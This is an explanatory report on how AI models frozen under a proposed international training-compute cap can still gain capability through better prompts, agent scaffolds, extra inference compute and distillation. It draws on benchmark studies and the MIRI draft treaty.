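# How AI models under a training cap can still gain capability through scaffolding, inference compute and distillation

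## What a training cap freezes and what a deployment-only permit allows

A training cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may spend on training an AI model. Some proposed international agreements would impose such a cap while letting people continue to use existing models. If states enforce it, the cap stops developers from training larger models, but it does less to limit the models already in use. The capability of those models depends partly on the software around them and on how much computation an operator spends on each answer, and their output can be used to train new models. Drafters of such an agreement need to know how much capability can still grow in these ways, and whether a permit to run a model needs to regulate them.

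*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the danger from superhuman AI. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work towards artificial superintelligence (AI that far outdoes people at every mental task), possibly for decades, while today's AI stays in use. They concede that the political will does not yet exist.

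### Weights, training and inference

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight, and training sets the weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the network processes a large body of data, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the result. Nobody writes the rules by hand; in a network for images, the early layers come to pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and Scher and colleagues stress that no one can tell from them with any certainty how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation.

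Developers train in stages. Pre-training is the first large run, on broad data, and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning on examples of a particular task, and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. Both stages change the weights, but at very different cost. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of the computation of pre-training in the usual case, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, one small robotics model aside. (Some writers use "post-training" more loosely. Bengio and colleagues include techniques that give a finished model more computation while it answers, which leave the weights alone.)

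Inference means running a trained model. The network computes an output from a user's prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, puts the cumulative computation for inference at up to several orders of magnitude above that for training. A training cap would add to this total, since chips that might have trained the next model could run existing ones instead.

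### Why the limit falls on training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The usual unit is the FLOP, which is one operation. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100 chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

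A regulator's main concern is what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained, and after training it may be too late. "Computational resources are an available proxy," they write. The proxy works because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors fall as its training compute rises. Capabilities tend to rise too, though less smoothly.

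Training compute is also practical to regulate because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Developers usually gain little by using less compute to evade the rules, since a smaller run tends to produce a weaker model. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the measure was written into law mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

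Training compute remains a rough measure of how capable or dangerous a model is. A small model with specialised biological data may be more dangerous than a large general one. Training methods also improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is why their draft restricts research as well as training.

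For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, to find the models that deserve a closer look. Existing law mostly does this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reporting above 10^26. The MIRI draft instead prohibits training above 10^24, a tenth of the European figure. The MIRI team defends the low number on the grounds that nobody knows how much training compute would suffice for a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. This argument supports caution in general but does not justify choosing 10^24 over nearby values, and the team acknowledges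 this by calling the thresholds its current best guess.

### The three limits in the MIRI draft

| Limit | What it applies to | Rule above the limit | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Monitoring and prior approval | About a week |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training | Ban | About 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Ban | About two years |

The draft lets anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate the first and last of the times using realistic but optimistic assumptions about how busy the chips are, and the middle one is scaled in proportion. The cluster limit is paired with the training limits so that somebody with unregistered hardware could reach the lowest training limit but would find the highest impractical.

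The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a little below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. The MIRI team estimates that a training run at the limit costs around a million dollars, so the ban would affect far more than the few richest companies.

For a training run between 10^22 FLOP and the relevant ban, a developer must report the run before starting and hand over the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, on site. The run may use only methods from an approved list, and the coalition's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight. The technical body can change the thresholds, subject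 to a veto by either of the two leading states, and can grant exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. MIRI's 2026 *Summary*, its plain-language version of the draft, gives the same three figures.

### Models older than the agreement

Article II of the draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement came into force as post-training, whatever its purpose, so the lower ban applies. For example, a developer could not lawfully resume pre-training an old model on fresh text using 5 × 10^23 FLOP, although a run of that size on a new model would be lawful with approval. Without this rule, a developer could take a model already trained with 10^25 FLOP and lawfully add almost another 10^24, ending up far above anything a newcomer could build.

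Scher and colleagues would leave such models in use because they conclude that preventing people from running them is not feasible. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall weights after release. Scher and colleagues conclude that preventing large modifications is feasible, since these need many chips and the coalition would be monitoring the chips.

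This reasoning covers only open-weight models, because a company that keeps its weights on its own servers could switch the model off if a treaty required it. The case for letting closed models keep running rests on the value of existing services and on a judgement about danger. The authors write that, as of August 2025, existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to advance superintelligence substantially. That judgement concerned the models of that date, with the software and computing budgets that people then gave them. The authors accept that an agreement would have to control inference too if a model could cause catastrophe merely by running. The permission to keep using old models therefore depends on how capable they are when the agreement begins, and on their not becoming much more capable afterwards.

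### What counts as a training run

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which are in practice its weights. The definition lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large searches over training settings that update the parameters, and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. A process counts as training if it searches for better weights, regardless of how much computation it uses or how much better the resulting system performs.

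Many ways of getting more from a model fall outside the definition of training because they don't optimise its weights. An operator can rewrite the prompt, connect the model to a web browser, give it a file of notes to consult, or put the same question to it a hundred times and keep the best answer. Elsewhere, Article II defines the "methods used to create frontier models" and explicitly excludes those that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting".

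Data generation is harder to classify. The draft's research rules may well cover it, because the same definition of methods includes it. The draft's FLOP limits don't seem to count it, because the model producing the data is running rather than being trained. Under the EU's AI Act, computation used to generate synthetic data counts towards the total for the model trained on it. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to generate text with an old model, then 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model on that text. The total under the EU rule is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. On a plain reading of the MIRI draft, it is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the training run may go ahead with approval.

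Developers could also reorganize their work so that less of it counts as training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them and an algorithm updates the weights, and this cycle repeats many times. Since the definition names reinforcement learning, the compute used to produce the answers presumably counts. A developer who generated and scored all the answers first, then trained on the best of them later, could argue that only the second step was a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, so a treaty would have to settle such questions itself.

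### Deployment-only permits, strict and partial freezes

A deployment-only permit allows a company to run an existing model and offer it to users, but not to train it further or train a larger one. The MIRI draft includes no permit by that name, but its rules for operators of existing models are nearly the same. Operators may keep running services such as the existing versions of ChatGPT on monitored chips, and inspectors check that the chips are not used for prohibited training.

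A deployment-only permit allows changes to the system but not to the model. Heim and Koessler define the "model" as the weights and source code, and the "system" as everything beyond them, such as the user interface and the model's calls to other models. They note that there is no commonly agreed boundary between the two. That boundary matters a great deal for a permit because users interact only with the system.

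Permits can also differ in how much they let the model change. A strict freeze allows no change to the weights, while a partial freeze allows a small amount of post-training. The MIRI draft amounts to a partial freeze, though its allowance is larger than it looks. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, the ceiling of 10^23 is 1%, which Heim and Koessler gave in 2024 as the usual share for fine-tuning. An ordinary round of fine-tuning by that year's standards would therefore fit. The ceiling also applies to each run separately, and neither the definitions nor the article on training has a rule for adding successive runs together. A series of runs, each just under 10^22 FLOP, would appear to need no approval, though the technical body might decide to treat the series as one run.

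A strict freeze is easier to state and check than a partial one, because an inspector can compare the file of weights with a reference copy. However, the developer could not use training to fix a fault found after the freeze or to update the model's knowledge. Read literally, a strict freeze would even forbid rounding the weights to fewer digits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. Rounding need not optimise anything, so it may not count as a training run under the MIRI definition. A strict freeze also means that an operator can only explain an unfamiliar tool to the model in the prompt, whereas a partial freeze lets the operator train the model to use it.

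### Three routes that stay open

Under either kind of freeze, capability can still grow in three ways.

- **A better system around the model:** the operator improves the prompts, the tools and the software that lets the model act in several steps, so that the same weights go to better use.
- **More computation per answer:** the operator lets the model reason at greater length or make many attempts, so that the gain comes from running it more.
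- **A new model trained on the old one's outputs:** a developer uses what the old model writes as training data, so that the gain ends up in a different set of weights.

Scaffolding and inference compute overlap in practice, since an agent that works on a task for hours needs both good tools and a lot of computation. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes extra inference in deployment from extra inference inside a training programme, and warns that extra inference in deployment could undermine rules that rely on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested concerns about both uses against public data. He found that the best results still take large amounts of training as well as inference, which weakens the concern about deployment. He found the concern about cheap synthetic data for training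 better models harder to dismiss.

Better scaffolding and more inference compute involve no training run, so none of the three FLOP limits applies to them. Distillation does require a training run for the new model, and the limits apply to that run, but they don't count the compute the old model used to produce the training data. A deployment-only permit stops its holder from training a larger model but, without some further condition, does not stop the holder from selling the old model's outputs to a developer who is permitted to train a new one.

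## Measuring gains made without retraining

In one sense, a model with frozen weights cannot improve, because the weights fix how it responds to any given input. But people often find that an old model can do something they had thought it couldn't do. Whether the model has become more capable depends on how "capable" is defined.

### Latent, elicited and system capability

Latent capability is the best performance any input could get from the weights, so a strict freeze fixes it. Elicited capability is the best anyone has gotten from them so far, and it can keep rising long after training ends. System capability is what the model achieves with a particular computing budget and scaffold (the software around it), and it can also rise under a freeze.

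In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% right when asked for the answer directly. They then started its reply with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its reasoning, and fed the reasoning back with a request for the final answer. Its score rose to 78.7% without any retraining. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

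Nobody had changed the weights, so the latent capability had been at least 78.7% all along. The elicited capability had changed because someone had found a better prompt. A regulator who tested the model shortly before would have measured less than a quarter of what it could do. Kojima and colleagues reached a still higher score, 93.0%, by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, and *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automated search that found a better opening phrase, which scored 82.0% without any examples. Testing can therefore establish only a lower bound on latent capability.

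The apparent size of a gain also depends on how good the original prompt was. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, step-by-step reasoning seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues reworded the request for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning, which eliminated almost all of the gain.

Researchers can estimate the gap between a model's latent and reliable capability by asking it the same question in several wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers (2026)* counts a question towards the latent maximum if the model answers at least one wording correctly, and towards reliable capability only if it answers all of them correctly. The ordinary score, from one wording, fell between the two. The latent maximum is a generous estimate, since a model that guesses will sometimes be right if asked often enough.

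A scaffold can also supply ability that the weights lack, such as when a model uses a calculator for arithmetic. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves, under an unproved assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that a bare model cannot solve with only brief reasoning. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models raised an unchanged GPT-5.4-mini's scores more than the scaffolds it wrote for itself did. Some of the best scaffolds contained ordinary code that solved the test's recurring patterns, so part of the gain is due to whoever wrote them. A system's capability can therefore exceed the latent capability of the weights, and freezing the weights does not set an upper bound on it.

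### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage scores are hard to compare across tests, since ten points may be a small step on one and a large step on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a given technique. This unit suits a training cap well because the cap is also measured in training compute.

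To find the gain, researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute C before and after adding the enhancement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the improved score. The gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments. Those results seldom included an unenhanced model that exactly matched the enhanced one's score, so the team often settled for a lower bound on the gain. To get one, they looked for a small model that, with the enhancement, beat a larger relative without it. For example, Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same amount of text, so the larger took about nine times the compute. On two sets of maths problems, the smaller version with step-by-step prompting beat the larger one without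 it, which gives a gain of at least about 9.

Where they had a little more data, they assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On one maths benchmark (a standard set of test questions), using 200 times the training compute raised the score by 20 points. An improved verifier, a model that rates candidate answers, raised it by 8 points. The verifier's gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

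They sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each, with the compute used for any extra training as a share of the original training compute.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
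| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05%, for the verifier | 200 times |
| Data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

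A summary of the work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute, at under 1% of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the result as a gain of about 5 times. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, so 20 times is not a maximum, and the 1% figure excludes the extra computation used for every answer.

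The headline also combines techniques that a strict freeze would allow with techniques that it would forbid. Only the prompting and scaffolding examples in the table need no training. The training that the others need is often small enough to fall below a treaty's limits. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 1% of the training compute is 10^22 FLOP, and the MIRI draft has no oversight below that level. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP.

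### A gain of 5 to 20 at the cap

Suppose a developer trains a model to the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP and then adds an enhancement. With a gain of 5, the model performs like one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about the training compute of gpt-oss-120B. With a gain of 20, it performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Both comparisons hold only for the tasks used to measure the gain.

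Toolformer had access to a translation system but showed no significant improvement at translation. A method that lets a model look up similar passages of text had a gain of 43 on one dataset and almost none on two others. Davidson and colleagues used a single paper for each enhancement, and they note that researchers tend to publish benchmarks on which their own method does well.

Some of the largest figures reflect the benchmark more than the enhancement. If extra training barely improves a score, any technique that does improve it appears equivalent to an enormous amount of training compute. For Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on maths and science papers, the logarithmic formula gave a gain of 1,200,000 on one benchmark when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues judged some of these estimates implausibly high. With agents, the method can fail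 altogether. A bare model cannot browse the web or run code however much training it has had, so C′ does not exist.

Gains also vary with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore expresses the gain as a function of compute and warns against treating any one value as a constant. Toolformer's base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so applying Toolformer's gain to a model at the cap means extrapolating to nearly seventy times as much training compute.

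A bigger problem for a treaty is that the 2023 figures mostly compare an enhanced model with a plain one, whereas before release, developers now train models to reason at length. A model frozen today therefore already has much of the gain those figures measured. Drafters need to know how much more it could gain, which the survey could not show.

### Why two gains may not multiply

If a gain of 5 and a gain of 20 multiplied, the model at the cap would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The gains would multiply only if each technique helped as much when combined with the other as it does alone. If the two techniques correct the same mistakes, the combined gain will be smaller.

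In Kojima and colleagues' tests, the step-by-step phrase on its own added 61 points on MultiArith and 30 on GSM8K. When they added it to a prompt that already had eight worked examples with reasoning, the MultiArith score fell from 93.0% to 92.8% and the GSM8K score rose from 48.7% to 51.5%. The phrase made little difference there because the examples had already got the model to reason in steps.

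Other pairs of techniques combine better. Adding majority voting to step-by-step reasoning raised a large PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1%, presumably because voting removes occasional slips that reasoning alone does not. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as more techniques are applied to one task, but they found too few studies that measured techniques both separately and together.

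### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published an experiment that separates the effect of training from that of scaffolding. It built agents on GPT-4 and gave them 195 tasks, ranging from repairing servers to answering difficult science questions. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and success rates had stopped rising by that point.

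METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The model succeeded on 5% of the tasks before post-training, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then kept that version and improved the scaffold by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and having the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model scored the eight actions and chose among them. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

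The rise from 5% to 30% thus came from changes to the weights, which a strict freeze would forbid. Even the last 8 points involved some training, since the reward model was a copy of GPT-4 METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable as an agent once its developer has competently fine-tuned it for that purpose. These figures probably overstate the contrast between the two gains somewhat. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so 5% may understate what those weights could do, and it did not try several obvious techniques on the later version.

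People disagree about whether post-training of this sort adds ability or uncovers it. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that it mostly extracts behaviour already latent in the pre-trained model. He compares it to a Formula 1 team that keeps the same chassis and engine all season and gains speed by refining the rest of the car. Others hold that post-training teaches specific skills, as when researchers improve a model's maths with millions of examples. Lambert accepts that it can teach new skills but thinks drawing out existing ones is far more efficient. The dispute matters less for a permit than it seems, because a strict freeze blocks any ability that only further training can bring out, whether that ability is latent or new.

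METR found only a small gain from scaffolding, but *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, with the paper's own simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The most likely explanation is that developers had designed the best scaffolds for that benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests, whereas METR's tasks were new to its agents. Consistent with this, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that two elaborate commercial scaffolds did no better than METR's general ones on METR's own tasks.

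### Estimates since 2023

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fits a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores and uses it to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match its reasoning counterpart. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match OpenAI's o1 on a set of advanced science questions. Across the models and tests, the multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

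Epoch AI could also separate the gain's two causes, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking on the same weights. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which for a tenfold gain means a little over threefold each. On these figures, an operator of frozen weights could get roughly a threefold gain from longer thinking alone. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training. Longer thinking also made the model produce 10 to 20 times as much text.

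The gain from a larger token budget depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that larger budgets added about 12 points on very hard maths and almost nothing on medical questions. They recommend reporting a model's performance over a range of budgets instead of a single score.

### Forecasting future gains

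Soon after the 2023 survey, two researchers working with SaferAI, a risk assessment organisation, tried to extend it into a forecast of how fast the gain available to a fixed base model grows as people invent new enhancements. This rate matters to anyone who releases a model's weights or loses control of them, because the model can still be improved afterwards. The researchers' estimates were very rough, and they warned that the work involved a lot of guesswork. Their main finding was that the existing data could not support a good forecast. They called for experiments on how enhancements combine, and for tests that measure dangerous abilities directly instead of averaging over ordinary benchmarks.

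In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how the best models of January 2026 would perform with a simple scaffold and with the best available one. The forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. They attribute the narrower gap on Cybench to less work on scaffolds for it, which suggests that a small measured gap can reflect a lack of scaffold development as well as a real limit on what scaffolds can add. Their forecast follows whichever model is best at each date, so it combines gains from better scaffolds with gains from better weights and cannot show how much a single frozen model would improve.

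## Prompts, tools and agent scaffolds

A bare language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A scaffold makes up for this by calling the model many times and acting on its output. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces a scaffold to three procedures that determine what the model sees, how its proposals become actions, and when the run ends.

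### One turn of the loop

A working scaffold can be very short. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) includes a 49-line scaffold made up of a few sentences of instructions, one tool that runs commands on a computer, and a loop.

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a description of the tool. Without the description, the model could not know that it is able to act at all.
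2. The model proposes an action, such as running the command that starts the program. At this point the proposal is only text.
3. The scaffold recognises the text as a tool call and runs the command, so the model's output now has an effect outside the conversation.
4. The scaffold adds whatever the command printed to the conversation. If that is an error message, the model now has a fact that neither its weights nor the user's question contained.
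5. The scaffold sends the whole conversation back, and the model chooses its next action in light of the error. The loop ends when the model replies without asking for a tool.

Xu deliberately left out context management and checking, and the resulting failures show why scaffolds need them. A model accepts only a limited amount of text per call (258,400 tokens for one model in the experiment), and the 49-line scaffold passed on everything a command printed. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions about a large collection of documents, a broad search could print tens of millions of characters, which exceeded the limit and ended the run. This happened on 65 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A later version of the scaffold truncated long outputs. The same model then narrowed its searches and answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly, and its overall score rose from 34% to 90%.

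Larger scaffolds also shorten or delete old messages when the conversation nears the context limit. They may delete something the model still needs, such as the user's requests.

The 49-line scaffold treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the task, even if the model has only described its answer without writing the file the user wanted. A completion check responds to such a reply by asking the model to confirm that it has delivered the output. A more thorough version clears the conversation and has the model review the files with only the original task as context.

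Some scaffolds make several model calls on every turn. In Triframe, one of METR's standard scaffolds, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. Scaffolds also enforce permissions and spending limits, so they are a natural place for rules on tool access.

### The same model under different scaffolds

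CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold the team had built for this benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding scaffold, and it scored 78%, as the team explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Later corrections to the grading raised the score to 95%, a gain unrelated to the scaffold.

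The better scaffold was also cheaper. The leaderboard's page *Claude Code* lists the run at $87, while its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $169 for CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1, however, did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The Princeton team suspects that Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Alternatively, the team says, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

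Other benchmarks show similar spreads. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collect published comparisons. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard scores for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test that ran each of four models with each of four scaffolds on the same tasks.

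| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% (CORE-Agent) | 78% (Claude Code) |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% (Claude Code) | 51% (CORE-Agent) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench | GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 81.8% (ForgeCode) |
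| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% (OpenHands) | 37.6% (Meta-Harness) |
| LOCA-Bench | MiniMax M3 | 12.7% (Pi CLI) | 87.0% (Codex CLI) |
| VitaBench | MiniMax M3 | 45.1% (Codex CLI) | 51.0% (DeepAgents) |

Claude Code ranks first in some rows and last in others, so no scaffold is best in every case. The gain from switching scaffolds also depends on how poor the old one was. The ForgeCode figure is less certain than the rest because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the public code.

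Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues for regulating inference partly because an agent's "capability resides in the scaffolding as much as the model". Zhang and colleagues' test, which crossed models with scaffolds, supports this only for some tasks. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long contexts, all four models did best with Codex CLI, and MiniMax M3's score varied more across scaffolds than scores varied across the four models under any one scaffold. On VitaBench, which simulates customer services, changing the scaffold moved MiniMax M3's score by six points, while replacing the model with the weaker Qwen3.6 lowered the score by about 18 to 23 points, depending on the scaffold. Scaffolds probably matter most when a task strains the model's context.

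Part of the variation in scores on small tests is noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models under four scaffolds on 15 shop-assistant tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 percentage points, but the noise from a single trial was about 13 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. A regulator concerned about one dangerous ability can therefore take little reassurance from an unchanged average.

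METR, however, found no clear advantage for commercial scaffolds over its own plainer ones. It compared them by time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR resampled its results many times. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

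The commercial products are mostly used with a person checking in, but METR's tasks ran without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, as if a user were present. Even so, the result suggests that a competent simple scaffold already gets most of what recent models can do on tasks of this kind, and that the largest gains come from replacing a scaffold that limited the model.

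Scaffolds can also supply know-how. A skill file contains written instructions for a kind of task, which the scaffold lets the model consult as needed. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested three models, each in its developer's own scaffold, with and without such files. Files prepared by people raised the pass rate by 18 to 25 points. When the models wrote their own files before starting, the pass rate fell by 8 to 12 points.

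A model can write useful files if a program tests and revises the drafts. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a 60.7% pass rate on the same benchmark with files improved this way, compared with 56.4% with human-prepared files and 45.5% without any files. The knowledge in such files can therefore come from trial and error as well as from human experts.

### Automated search for better scaffolds

The same approach works on the scaffold's whole code. In the system built by Lee and colleagues, a coding agent reads the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold tried so far. It works out why runs failed, writes new versions, tests them and repeats the cycle. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. In one experiment, the agent designed a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems before the model attempts an olympiad-level maths question. This scaffold raised scores by an average of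 4.7 points across five models, although the search had used only one of them. A scaffold developed on one capped model could therefore help others.

Lee and colleagues used one model to improve another's scaffold, while Xu had each model rewrite its own. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, read the records of its attempts, and edited the scaffold's code. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold grew from 49 lines to 430 in the first of three runs of this process. On tasks not used in the rounds, its average score over the three runs rose from 55.7% to 60.6%, slightly above the 59.6% it got with Codex, the scaffold OpenAI's engineers had built for it. GLM-5.3 gained about as much.

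The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 46.5% to 37.2%. It had made its scaffold delete too much of the conversation. This made its runs longer, but Luna misidentified the cause and made the scaffold delete even more. With Codex, Luna scored 54.8%. A weak model may thus gain a lot from a scaffold someone else writes, even when it cannot write a good one itself.

These searches cost little compared with a training run at the MIRI team's proposed cap, which the team estimates at around a million dollars. *Evo-Bench* (2026) compared nine models at improving a scaffold and measured the cost of writing the changes. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost more than $500 per run, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a working improvement for under a dollar. The best result was still slightly below that of the human-engineered scaffold.

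The finished scaffold need not cost much more to run, either. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), an automatically improved scaffold raised a fixed Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 38.6% to 50.9% on 361 tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, while the total cost of running the tasks rose from $27.30 to $34.20. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports scaffolds that cost 23 cents per task to run, compared with 40 to 56 cents for hand-built ones.

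This kind of search closely resembles training in form. Xu modelled the procedure on training, with batches of tasks and a shrinking limit on new code in place of a falling learning rate. But the search edits a file of code and does not change the model's weights, so it does not count as a training run under the MIRI draft.

It is unclear how much the search itself contributes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that a search makes many attempts at each task, and that repeated sampling alone would raise scores. They compared search with repeated sampling on Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving both the same budget. Without access to the tests, making five attempts and letting the model choose one raised the average score across three models from 68.2% to 72.3%, while searching for a better scaffold lowered it to 67.4%. When they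 searched on 45 tasks and tested on 34 others, the average stayed at 63.2%.

Xu also kept the test tasks separate and still found a gain. For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out, so the very bare starting scaffold may explain much of the difference. But for GLM-5.3, more than half came from answers that had previously been wrong.

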